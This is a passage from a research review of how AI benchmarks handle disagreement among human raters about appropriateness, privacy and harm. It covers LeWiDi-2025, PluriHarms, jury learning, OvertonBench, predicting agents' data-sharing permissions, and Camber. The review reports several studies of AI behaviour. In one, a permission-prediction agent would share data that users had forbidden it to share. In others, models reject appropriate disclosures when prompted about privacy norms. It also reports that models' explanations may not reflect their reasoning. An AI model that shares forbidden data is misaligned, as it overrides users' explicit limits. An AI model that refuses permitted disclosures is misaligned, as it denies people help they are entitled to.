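| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | how sarcastic a response is, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 |
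| MultiPICo | whether a social media reply is ironic, in nine languages | 18,778 | 506 |
| Paraphrase Detection | how far two questions are paraphrases, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 500 | 4 |

Teams could predict the soft label for each item, the answer each rater gave, or both. The organisers scored soft labels by Manhattan distance on the irony and implication data and by Wasserstein distance on the two ordered scales. They scored predictions of individual raters' answers by the proportion that were wrong or, on the ordered scales, by the average error as a fraction of the scale. They had dropped cross-entropy, which earlier editions used, because research had found that it behaves counterintuitively.

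The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most common distribution or answer in the training data. Lower scores are better.

| Dataset | Soft label, best | Soft label, baseline | Individual, best | Individual, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | .746 | 1.170 | .156 | .239 |
| Irony | .422 | .518 | .289 | .316 |
| Paraphrase | .983 | 3.231 | .080 | .362 |
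| Implication | .233 | .595 | .124 | .345 |

Systems did best on the paraphrase and implication data, where the same four people had labelled the items and explained their answers. Irony was much harder. The best system's prediction of the share of raters who would see irony was off by 21 percentage points on average (a Manhattan distance of .422), compared with 26 for the baseline. The best system got 29 per cent of individual answers wrong, compared with 32 per cent for the baseline, and no other system beat the baseline significantly on this measure.

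The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a language model trained further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then on each dataset in the competition. To predict a rater's answer, it used a prompt containing as many of that person's past answers as possible. Including these answers produced large gains, while adding demographic information made almost no difference. The third-place system, twinhter, used a much smaller model and treated each pair of text and rater as a separate training example. It scored best on the paraphrase and implication data.

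DeMeVa came second without training a model. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten of a rater's past answers and asked it to predict the next one. The models they tried learned personal habits, such as one rater's tendency to choose the label 0, but often predicted unanimity on items that only seemed straightforward. In one exchange, someone recalled when a person could live on a few small coins, and the reply asked how old they were. Most raters found the reply ironic, though nothing in the post made irony obvious.

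All three systems predicted each rater's answer and then combined the predictions into a soft label. This is good evidence that modelling individuals helps to predict the distribution, but other methods can also work. The PromotionGo team tied for first place on soft labels for irony without using any information about the raters. It trained its system to reduce Manhattan distance directly. Another team found that averaging several runs of a model reliably improved predictions, but generating several answers and selecting the best, which works in mathematics, did not.

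*Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that models predicted the distribution of answers better when given information about who the raters were. Even with that information, their predictions were less accurate on items where raters disagreed more.

None of the LeWiDi datasets contains judgments about what behaviour is appropriate. Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the systems never had to predict the answers of an unfamiliar rater. An office assistant would often have to do that, because it is unlikely to have a record of how each colleague judges disclosures.

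### PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of requests to AI assistants that people might disagree about. They took 5,692 requests from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write eleven versions of each, ranging from benign to plainly harmful. Versions of a request about locks might range from how a lock works to how to pick one without leaving a trace. An algorithm then selected 150 of the 62,612 versions, covering many kinds of harm and favouring those in the middle of the range.

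One hundred people in the United States rated all 150 requests from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). They were told to assume that the assistant would answer helpfully and accurately. Ratings generally rose with the intended level of harm (correlation .59). People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range, so the selection of requests largely worked as intended.

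Features of the requests explained 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Requests that involved harm to children, self-harm or crime got higher ratings. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 per cent, or 6.9 per cent when the statistical model included combinations of traits. Raters who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Some traits also changed how much a feature mattered. More liberal raters, for example, put slightly more weight on harm to children.

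Li and colleagues conclude that disagreement is systematic, not simply noise. Their figures support this, but the effects are so small that knowing someone's traits would barely help predict their ratings. Martin and Shilton's survey of phone apps had a similar result.

A person's past ratings were much more useful. The researchers set aside 50 requests and tested how closely different systems could predict each individual's ratings of them:

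| System | What it had to go on | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | nothing | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, safe or unsafe | the request | 40.3 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | the request | 36.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | the request | 26.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | everyone's average ratings of 100 other requests | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | a summary of the person's values | 23.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | the person's own ratings of 100 other requests | 19.6 |

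WildGuard, a specialised model that classifies requests as simply harmful or not, did worse than random guesses, probably because many people's ratings were far from both 0 and 100. Another specialised model, SafetyAnalyst, improved from 36.1 to 31.1 when the researchers fitted it to individuals. GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4.1 with a person's own ratings, at 19.5.

Some of the error from using average ratings is unavoidable. If twelve people rate a request 80 and eight rate it 20, any single prediction will be off by at least 24 points on average. This error therefore doesn't show that the systems misjudged what people think overall. The results do show that individuals differ from one another consistently. These scores don't measure whether the systems could predict the spread of ratings.

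### Whose distribution it is

A soft label describes the people who happened to rate the item. Half the raters of the surgery case have managed staff. If only a fifth of the people in an office have done so, and each group judges as it did among the raters, 78 per cent of the office would object (.2 × .3 + .8 × .9). A system that correctly predicted 78 per cent for that office would lose marks against a label of .60. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* explicitly states the necessary assumption that the raters represent the population.

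In the surgery case, a majority label would flip to "appropriate" once more than two-thirds of the raters had managed staff, whereas the soft label would shift gradually. Designers can also name the population they have in mind and reweight the answers to match it, but only by characteristics they recorded. The LeWiDi datasets all include raters' age and gender, but reweighting by these wouldn't help if the real division were between people who have managed staff and people who haven't. Even a well-chosen sample has sampling error, which is considerable with only twenty raters.

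### Slips, convictions and reasons

Suppose two of twenty raters accept a disclosure because they misread it, and two accept a different disclosure because they see nothing wrong with it. Both items get the same soft label, .90 for "object" and .10 for "accept". A system that predicts everyone would object to the first disclosure loses marks, even though everyone who understood that disclosure objected to it.

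Designers can reduce this problem by asking raters to check the answers. VariErr NLI added a second round in which the four raters judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. LeWiDi-2025 used only the first-round answers, so its soft labels may include answers that the raters later rejected.

Mistakes may not be the main reason raters disagree. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked raters whether a statement followed from a photo's caption and, later, whether it followed from the photo itself. Five people judged each of 225 pairs and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two, so people were somewhat less sure about the split items but hardly guessing. Confidence doesn't rule out error, though, since someone who misreads a caption may still be sure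 of the answer.

The raters' explanations also revealed differences that the labels did not. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations, each pair from one person who judged the same statement once against the caption and once against the photo. In 157 pairs, the person gave the same label for different reasons. The same can happen with judgments of appropriateness. One rater may object to the surgery disclosure because medical facts are private, and another because the manager hadn't asked. Both count towards the .60, but only the second would accept the disclosure if the manager had asked.

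### Predicting opinion and acting well

An agent can predict opinion perfectly and still behave badly. Suppose two assistants both predict that 60 per cent of people would object to the surgery disclosure. One tells the manager about the surgery anyway, and the other gives only the return date. Both get the same score against the soft label, and scoring their actions would require another rule to turn the distribution into a verdict on a single action. Copying the distribution would also be a poor rule for the agent to follow, because an assistant that revealed colleagues' surgery to managers 40 per cent of the time to match the raters would treat those colleagues arbitrarily.

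Popular opinion can also be wrong. If most people in a workplace thought it was fine to tell managers about colleagues' psychiatric appointments, an accurate system would predict that opinion, but the prediction alone wouldn't justify the disclosure. The people with the most to lose from a disclosure may be a minority, and a soft label gives their answers no extra weight.

Defenders of soft labels can accept these points and still use the labels to test what a system knows about people's judgments, rather than how it acts. That knowledge is useful to an assistant deciding whether to check with the user. But a high score then supports a narrower claim than the name "norm-conformity benchmark" suggests. The .60 is the correct figure for the share of the twenty raters who objected. Anyone who also wants to use it as a standard of conduct has to explain why the agent's behaviour should depend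 on that share.

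## The view that each person or group should keep its own label

The soft label of .60 for the surgery case doesn't show who objected. Three of the ten raters who have managed staff objected, compared with nine of the ten who have never managed anyone. A different disclosure would get the same soft label if six of the ten in each group objected to it. An assistant that works for a team with no management experience should probably treat the two cases differently, because nine in ten of its users would object to the first and six in ten to the second.

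Perspectivism is the position that labels should stay attached to the people or groups who gave them. A perspectivist benchmark stores a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item, along with whatever the researchers know about the raters. Anyone can use this table to calculate a majority label or a soft label for each item. The table is worth keeping even if a designer eventually publishes one label per item, because it can't be reconstructed from those labels.

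Many perspectivists also think that a system's behaviour should depend on who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, point out that LGBTQ+ people may know more about transphobic comments than the public does, so a moderator may want to give their judgments more weight. In the surgery case, both groups could claim relevant knowledge. People who have managed staff know what a manager needs to arrange cover, while people who haven't may find it easier to imagine being the absent colleague.

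If the benchmark reports results by group, an agent gets several scores for the surgery case:

| The agent's judgment | Agrees with, of all twenty | Of those who have managed staff | Of those who have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 12 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Appropriate | 8 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

### One output per rater

The researcher already has everyone's answers for the benchmark items, but a system that judges a new situation from the same people's points of view has to predict each person's answer. A multitask model, which Davani and colleagues applied to raters in 2022, can do this. A shared language model processes the text, and a separate output predicts each rater's answer. The shared part learns from everyone's answers, while each output learns only from one rater's. A model of the surgery raters would have twenty outputs. Averaging all twenty would predict the soft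 label, and averaging the ten for one group would predict that group's share.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), a study of moral judgments about texts, reports that models of individual raters do about as well as models trained on majority labels, and sometimes better, while capturing more of the variation. But it also describes earlier work in which predictions for individual raters were unstable because each had labelled few items. Models of individual raters also have no output for someone who has labelled nothing.

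### Jury learning

In jury learning, developers choose whose votes count and the system predicts those votes. Gordon and colleagues demonstrated it on 107,620 social media comments, each of which five people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. The 17,280 raters had also given their gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. The system works in four steps:

1. The developer allocates the seats on a jury, for example six to women and six to men.
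2. The system randomly draws raters from the dataset who fit those seats.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the new comment, and averages the predictions.
4. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median verdict, along with how often the juries differed.

The predictions draw on the text, the groups a rater belongs to and the rater's own past answers. On new comments, they were off by .61 points on average. A model that made the same prediction for every rater was off by .90, and a version that used raters' groups but not their past answers was off by .81. Group membership alone therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement. The model that made the same prediction for every rater was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of .83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters. With jury learning, these errors were .62 and .65.

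The jury's verdict depends on how the developer allocates the seats. For a yes-or-no question, the expected share of jurors who object is

v = (1/n) Σₖ pₖsₖ

where n is the number of seats, pₖ is the number given to group k, and sₖ is the share of that group who would object. In the surgery case, a jury with six seats for each group gives (6 × .3 + 6 × .9) / 12, or .60. With nine seats for people who have managed staff and three for people who haven't, the share falls to .45 and the verdict changes to "appropriate". Gordon and colleagues call the smallest change in seats that reverses a decision a "counterfactual jury". It shows developers how much a verdict depends on their choice of jury, but not which jury is right.

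The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed the designs of 16. The share of non-White jurors in these juries was 2.9 times the share among raters in the original dataset, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as large. Using these juries changed the system's classification of 14 per cent of comments. This is good evidence that the choice of raters matters in practice, but it doesn't show whether the new classifications were better.

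### What followed jury learning

A year later, *DICES Dataset* (2023) applied a similar idea to evaluating chatbots. A large and diverse pool of people rated the safety of conversations, so that researchers could compare the answers of different populations. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models simulate people, reuses the part of the dataset with 990 conversations. For that part, the 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India, and each question had an average of about 72 answers.

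Researchers later focused more on individuals. LeWiDi-2025 included a separate task of predicting each rater's answers. Earlier models of individuals did not capture differences between groups well, so *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) uses a network of specialised parts to model individual and group variation together.

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far, covering 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets. It measured each rater's disagreement as the average share of other raters who gave a different answer to the same item. On the surgery case alone, this would be 8 of 19 for a rater who objects to the disclosure and 12 of 19 for one who accepts it.

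The algorithms predicted a person's ratings less accurately the more that person disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the mean squared error rose by .025 times the squared width of the scale. On a 100-point scale, this would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The number of ratings a person had given did not significantly affect accuracy.

This is awkward for perspectivists, because the people whose views a majority label discards are also the people these systems predict worst. Carelessness may partly explain this, since someone who clicks at random will disagree with others and be hard to predict. Lowmanstone and colleagues relied on the datasets' creators to remove such answers.

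### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Benchmark designers often want labels for each country, and asking a language model for them would be much cheaper than running surveys. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models can estimate how norms differ between societies. It uses a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated everyday scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours, such as arguing or kissing, with 10 situations. The researchers asked four language models to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society.

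For each scenario, they compared how widely the models' estimates and the survey averages varied between societies. They also calculated the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages across societies, to test whether the models correctly identified which societies were more accepting.

| Model | Size of differences between societies, relative to the survey | Average correlation across societies | Average error within a society, in points |
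|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | .27 | .87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | .24 | .93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | .23 | .68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | .33 | .85 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies, which can reverse a label. If a behaviour averages −.2 in one society and 1.0 in another, a model that halves the difference but keeps the same midpoint would estimate .1 and .7, turning the first society's mild disapproval into approval.

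The correlations show that the models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. Even a correlation of .33 accounts for only about a ninth of the variation. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey and inconsistency in the models' answers raised the averages only slightly, to between .26 and .40. The accuracy that Strimling and colleagues found for American averages therefore doesn't extend to differences between countries.

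The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlations averaged .62 for kissing and .58 for flirting, but .12 for using a mobile phone and .07 for talking. All four models tended to be more accurate when respondents thought the main objection to a behaviour would be that it was vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how countries differ on these behaviours, which would give models more relevant training text. If so, models may predict poorly how countries differ on what colleagues can tell a manager, which is rarely a question of vulgarity.

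The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in local languages, so the researchers repeated the test in local languages for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Average correlations rose by .04 to .12, and the models recovered between 22 and 69 per cent of the missing variation. But when the researchers tried all combinations of four societies and four languages, the extra variation matched the survey better in only two of the four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

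When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth those estimates were second closest. The actual American ratings matched less closely, ranking between 4th and 24th out of the 90 societies. An assistant that doesn't know where its user lives may therefore default to norms that are closer to its own estimates of American judgments than to the judgments Americans actually make.

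The survey is an imperfect answer key because, on average, 70 per cent of respondents in a society were students, and the samples were not nationally representative. The sampling probably doesn't explain the results, since asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its correlation with the students' own answers, from .28 to .30. All four models now have successors, which may do better. The test also used only each society's average, which can be the same whether most people are lukewarm or strongly divided.

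### OvertonBench

Researchers can also group people by their answers instead of by country or demographic category. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* to test whether a model's reply represents the range of views people hold. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, is named after the Overton window, the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable in public debate. The study involved 1,208 people in the United States, 60 questions and eight models.

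Participants voted on one another's written answers to a question, and an algorithm grouped people who voted alike. People approved of 85 per cent of the statements from others in their own group, compared with 49 per cent of those from outside it. They also rated how well each model's reply represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. A viewpoint counts as covered if the people who hold it give the reply an average of at least 4:

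coverage = viewpoints covered / all viewpoints

A model's overall score is its average coverage across the questions. The eight models scored between .35 and .41 out of 1. When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the models represented it, the score was still only .69. On gun control, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of the six groups that participants fell into, and the other seven models covered none.

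Coverage differs from matching a distribution because it ignores how many people hold each view. Suppose the raters of the surgery case form two groups, one that considers medical facts private and one that thinks managers need to know. A reply that explains both views well enough to satisfy both groups scores 1. A reply that defends only privacy scores .5, even if 19 of the 20 raters hold that view. A system that only reports that 60 per cent of people object would match the soft label, but might leave both groups feeling that it had ignored their reasons.

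Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a version that weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it. Weighting can change the score a lot. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but only 7 per cent of participants held those four. A designer should probably publish both scores, since a model can do well on the unweighted score while failing to represent most people, or on the weighted score while ignoring every small group.

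Coverage is a reasonable goal for advice. When a user asks whether to mention the surgery, an assistant can explain both views. But when it writes to the manager, it can't satisfy both groups by including two opposing messages.

### Predicting each user's permissions

In the most individual form of perspectivism, each user's own judgments are the ground truth for that user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which data a person would let an agent share. They showed 205 people in the United States requests that an agent might handle, such as retrieving tax details. For each piece of data, participants could choose "always share" or "never share", or they could allow or refuse sharing this time and be asked again.

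The researchers gave a language model the user's past decisions, demographics and attitudes to privacy, and added confident predictions based on people who had made similar decisions. The combined system predicted 85.1 per cent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 per cent on the quarter of requests where it was most confident.

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 69 per cent were to share, so an agent that always shared would have been right 69 per cent of the time. Without any of the user's past decisions, the system was right 66.9 per cent of the time, but it identified about 69 per cent of refusals, all of which an agent that always shared would have missed. Its accuracy rose to 77.7 per cent when it had the user's decisions on one to four earlier requests. As in jury learning, a person's own answers were much more useful than a description of the person.

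The researchers also scored only the answers "always" and "never", which made up about 45 per cent of the total, and left out the cases where people wanted the agent to ask again. Those cases may well be harder to predict. Even among the scored answers, the system did worst on the kinds of data people disagreed about sharing. It was right every time about hobbies, but only 64 per cent of the time about employment details and 59 per cent about payment methods. It would also have shared 15 per cent of the data that users had said never to share. Wu and colleagues propose that an assistant use such predictions for routine requests and ask the user about the rest, which seems reasonable.

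### Differences within groups

Group labels can hide disagreement just as a majority label can. If the benchmark records "appropriate" as the view of people who have managed staff, it leaves out the three who object. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view from their group's average. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, similarly criticises research that compares a targeted community with everyone else, because members of the community disagree among themselves.

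In the surgery case, knowing a rater's group helps predict their judgment. Guessing that people who have managed staff accept the disclosure and everyone else objects would be right for 16 of the 20 raters, compared with 12 for guessing that everyone objects. With real groups, this information often helps less. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes earlier work in which adding demographic groups to a model of individual raters produced no significant gain. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that giving a language model more demographic information about a rater can reduce its agreement with people.

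One reason may be that models exaggerate what a group label implies. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey answers with those of models answering as the respondents. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent.

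This is compatible with the finding that models make societies look too similar. Suppose groups' average ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and individuals' ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 3. Group membership then explains 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, of the variation. Suppose a model makes the groups too similar by halving the standard deviation between them to 0.5. If it also makes the members of each group nearly identical, with a standard deviation of only 0.4, group membership explains 0.25/(0.25 + 0.16), or 61 per cent, of the variation.

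The stereotyping objection is therefore strong against labels that a model predicted from someone's demographics, but much weaker against labels that people gave themselves, as long as the benchmark reports the spread within each group as well as the average.

### Small cells and the choice of groups

Dividing raters into groups leaves fewer answers in each cell, or combination of group and item. With ten raters per group in the surgery survey, the true share who object could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent among people who have managed staff, and from 56 to nearly 100 per cent among people who haven't. Each DICES question has about 72 answers, which would leave about 18 per cell if divided evenly by country and gender, and about six if also divided into three age brackets. In the study of 90 societies, the median cell had 54 ratings and the smallest had one. OvertonBench had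 about 60 people per question and sorted them into as many as 19 viewpoints, an average of roughly three people per viewpoint.

Designers also have to decide which groups to count, and they can define groups only by the characteristics they recorded. Because groups may differ on some items and agree on others, *Who and What?* (2026) examined up to 19 characteristics of raters together with more than 300 features of the texts.

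Testing many characteristics also risks false positives. If a researcher ran 19 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold and none of the characteristics mattered, there would still be a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. Choosing the groups before looking at the answers helps. Grouping people by their votes, as in OvertonBench, avoids demographic categories, but it can make a gradual range of opinion look like separate camps.

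Designers often use countries as the groups because the data already come in that form. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, trained a model to state the norms that apply in a situation, using 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. On one benchmark of cultural questions, guidance from this model raised the share of replies that reflected a relevant norm from 52 to 77 per cent. But 610 norms is about five per country, and a statement of what people in a country do can't show whether they disagree about it.

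### People affected by an action who are not its user

Personal answer keys are most convincing when the data belong to the user. Someone who lets an assistant share their music history is making a decision about themselves. But the requests that Wu and colleagues studied also included children's names, and in the surgery case the information belongs to a colleague. If the user has always let the assistant tell the manager everything, a benchmark based on the user's permissions would reward the assistant for mentioning the surgery, without giving the colleague any say.

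Jury learning offers a partial answer. Gordon and colleagues describe "conditional juries", whose makeup depends on the case, so that women get more seats when a comment may be misogynistic. For disclosures about someone's health, a designer could reserve seats for people who have taken medical leave. The researcher would have to ask raters whether they have taken such leave when collecting the labels, and justify the number of seats reserved.

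Such a jury would represent people who have been in a similar position, but consulting it would still be different from asking the colleague. Its members could say what they would have wanted, without knowing whether the colleague had already told the manager about the surgery or had asked the assistant to keep it private.

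## The view that raters split because the case leaves out facts

If raters of the surgery case make different assumptions about whether the colleague consented, they are judging different situations, so their verdicts don't conflict. On this view, many splits arise this way, and the remedy is to add the missing facts to the case.

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) surveys why people disagree about toxic comments and lists, as one cause, that raters infer different contexts. For example, a rater who takes a comment as a reply to someone else's toxic comment may judge it less harshly. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) adds that raters rarely receive context, so their unstated assumptions may be an overlooked source of disagreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes the same problem even in judgments of whether one sentence follows from another.

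Suppose we tell the raters that the colleague had agreed the manager could know, and 19 of the 20 now call the message appropriate. The number of pairs of raters who agree rises from 94 to 171, out of 190. At least eleven of the twelve original objectors therefore did not object to an assistant passing on medical news as such. The one who still objects may think like Ben, who gives consent no weight because employees can hardly refuse.

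Missing facts could even explain the gap between the two groups of raters. Suppose that in both groups 95 per cent accept the disclosure if they believe the colleague consented, and 5 per cent accept it if they don't. The share who accept the original message (a) then depends only on the share who assume consent (c):

a = .95c + .05(1 − c)

Seven of the ten raters who have managed staff accepted the message, which implies that 72 per cent of them assumed consent. One of the ten who have never managed anyone accepted it, which implies that 6 per cent assumed consent. Those who have managed staff may assume consent more often because they remember employees telling them about operations. If so, a benchmark with a separate label for each group would wrongly record a difference in guesses about consent as a difference in norms.

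### Housework in imagined couples

In *Housework as a Woman's Job?*, Auspurg and Düval (2024) tested this kind of explanation in Germany. Surveys often classify people as "traditional" or "egalitarian" from their answers to general statements about men and women. Auspurg and Düval suspected that some "traditional" respondents were picturing a woman who worked shorter hours and earned less than her partner, and would expect more housework from a man in the same position.

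Their 1,247 respondents, aged 24 to 47, each rated three descriptions of couples, giving 3,738 ratings. Each description stated how much of the housework one partner did, and respondents rated that share from −5 (it should be much smaller) to +5 (it should be much larger). The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three levels of information: nothing about the couple's jobs, both partners' working hours, or their hours and relative incomes. On average, the women in the detailed descriptions worked and earned as much as the men.

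Earlier in the interview, 40 respondents had disagreed that men should do as much housework as women, and the researchers classed them as traditional. Those who read nothing about jobs gave ratings implying that women should do 67 per cent of the housework, or 20 hours a week to the man's 10. Those who read about working hours gave ratings about one point lower, which corresponds to a roughly equal division. Among the 990 egalitarian respondents, the ratings differed by only about a quarter of a point.

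Auspurg and Düval could also infer what respondents had assumed by checking which detailed versions got the same rating as the vague one. For traditional respondents, the woman in these versions worked the same hours as her partner or 10 to 20 hours less. For everyone else, the closest match was the version with equal hours. Benchmark designers could use the same comparison. If people who have managed staff accept the original surgery message as often as the version with consent, they were probably assuming consent.

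The evidence about traditional respondents is thin. There were 40 of them, or about 13 at each of the three levels of information. The fall in their ratings was statistically significant when descriptions gave working hours, but not when they also gave incomes (p = .11). Different people read each version, so the results don't show anyone changing their mind. With so few people, a moderate preference for women doing more could also have gone undetected. The result for all respondents together is firmer but small, at a quarter of a point on the 11-point scale. The experiment is good evidence that vague questions exaggerate differences in norms, but not that traditional and egalitarian respondents have the same norms.

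### Camber

Yi, Suciu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Reasoning in Ambiguous Contexts*, looked for missing facts in cases like those an office assistant faces. They took the cases in PrivacyLens and a similar benchmark, ConfAIde, which are all inappropriate disclosures, and wrote an appropriate counterpart for each. This gave them 986 cases based on PrivacyLens and 540 based on ConfAIde.

In one PrivacyLens case, an insurance agent sends a client's insurance information to a coworker in a direct message. The label is "inappropriate", but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the disclosure, assuming that the company followed standard security protocols. Yi and colleagues point out in their slides that the coworker might be covering for the agent, who is on leave, or a friend who wants to gossip.

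Their framework, Camber, finds and fills such gaps in four steps:

1. A language model judges each case and explains its verdict.
2. Researchers read a sample of the explanations, look for assumptions that the case doesn't support, and sort them into nine kinds.
3. A language model adds a fact of one kind to each case, written to fit the existing label. For the insurance case, it might add that the client did not agree to the sharing.
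4. Models judge the expanded cases.

Before the expansion, the models' verdicts depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. Yi and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of accepted disclosures that are labelled appropriate and recall (R) is the share of appropriate disclosures that the model accepts. Gemini scored 76.8 out of 100 on the PrivacyLens cases when they asked only whether it was okay to share the information. When they also told it to consider privacy norms, it rejected many more appropriate disclosures and its score fell to 56.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the largest drop, from 85.5 to 49.6 on ConfAIde. Even paraphrasing the question, such as by asking whether sharing was "appropriate" instead of "okay", changed Gemini's score by up to 9.8 points.

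On the PrivacyLens cases, adding a fact about consent reduced the gap between Gemini's scores with the two prompts from about 21 points to 7. It also reduced the effect of paraphrasing to 3.9 points. The next table shows how many points each kind of fact added to Gemini's score with the plain question, which started at 76.8 on PrivacyLens and 84.9 on ConfAIde.

| What the added fact settles | PrivacyLens | ConfAIde |
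|---|---|---|
| Whether the person concerned consented | +18.5 | +8.2 |
| Whether the platform's content rules allow it | +16.8 | +2.6 |
| Whether the information is sensitive | +16.7 | +7.3 |
| Whether it follows an earlier practice or agreement | +15.0 | +6.4 |
| Whether the channel is suitable | +14.4 | +1.2 |
| Whether such sharing is standard practice | +14.4 | +4.0 |
| What the purpose is | +11.5 | +0.9 |
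| Whether the sender has permission to share it | +11.1 | +8.0 |
| Whether the recipient has permission to receive it | +8.9 | +1.7 |
| Nothing (neutral detail about one part of the case) | −5.0 to +4.8 | −2.0 to +0.7 |

Yi and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers that are k. Entropy is 0 when all the answers match and highest when they divide evenly. In the surgery case, base-2 entropy would fall from .97 to .29 when raters learn that the colleague agreed. The researchers also asked Gemini about each original case 100 times. On PrivacyLens, the average entropy of its answers was .23 for appropriate disclosures and .09 for inappropriate ones, so its answers varied more when the disclosure was appropriate.

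Human raters showed the same pattern. For 180 cases, three people judged the original and three others judged the expanded version. All nine kinds of added fact reduced disagreement about inappropriate disclosures, and seven of them also reduced disagreement about appropriate ones. When a case of appropriate disclosure stated that the person had consented, the raters always agreed.

These results probably overstate how much missing facts matter. The model that wrote the facts knew the label and chose facts to support it, so anyone who followed the hint would agree more often with the label and with other raters. The six human raters were also the paper's authors. Filling a gap that Gemini had mentioned in its explanation helped no more than filling a different one. Yi and colleagues suggest that models' explanations don't reliably reflect their reasoning, but the result would be the same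 if any fact that hinted at the label helped.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) added facts without a correct answer in mind. People and language models compared two replies to questions like "Is coffee good for you?", with or without details about the user, such as whether they had high blood pressure. The details raised agreement by about 3 to 5 percentage points among people and 3 to 10 among model judges, and could reverse which of two models ranked higher. The raters judged quality, not appropriateness, but the modest gain among people is probably a better guide to what a benchmark designer can expect.

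### Adding facts until the split stops shrinking

Designers can find out which part of a case people dispute by adding relevant facts until more facts no longer reduce the split among raters. They first ask raters what they assumed, then write two versions of the case, one in which the most common assumption is true and one in which it is false. New raters judge both versions, and the designers repeat the process with any version that still divides them.

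For the surgery case, the (invented) results might look like this:

| Facts added | Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 12 |
| The colleague agreed that the manager could know | 19 | 1 |
| Nobody asked the colleague | 4 | 16 |
| Nobody asked the colleague, and the manager is only curious | 1 | 19 |
| Nobody asked the colleague, and the manager has to plan months of cover | 9 | 11 |
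| As above, and the manager has asked for the reason | 10 | 10 |

The designer now has two items with nearly unanimous labels and one contested item about whether a manager's practical need can justify a disclosure without consent. This disagreement is much more specific than the original 12 to 8 split, and the designer can treat it differently from the settled items.

*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) proposes a similar loop. Raters mark the range of ratings they would accept for each item. Wide ranges suggest that individual raters are unsure, while ranges that barely overlap suggest that raters disagree. The researchers add context to items with wide ranges, use discussion to write new guidelines for items on which raters disagree, and repeat the process until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

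They tested one round on 50 pairs of words rated for similarity and 50 online comments rated for toxicity. Context narrowed the ranges for the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21 and 26 per cent respectively. But average disagreement rose by 2 and 4 per cent when they added context to every item, though neither increase was significant by their standard. They suggest that once raters understood a comment's setting, they began to disagree about what counts as toxic. Extra facts can therefore expose different standards as well as clear up misunderstandings.

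The most ambiguous tenth contained only five items in each task, and items with extreme scores tend to score less extremely when researchers measure them again. A benchmark designer should therefore have new raters judge the original case alongside the expanded versions. Otherwise, the designer could credit the added fact with resolving a split that shrank by chance.

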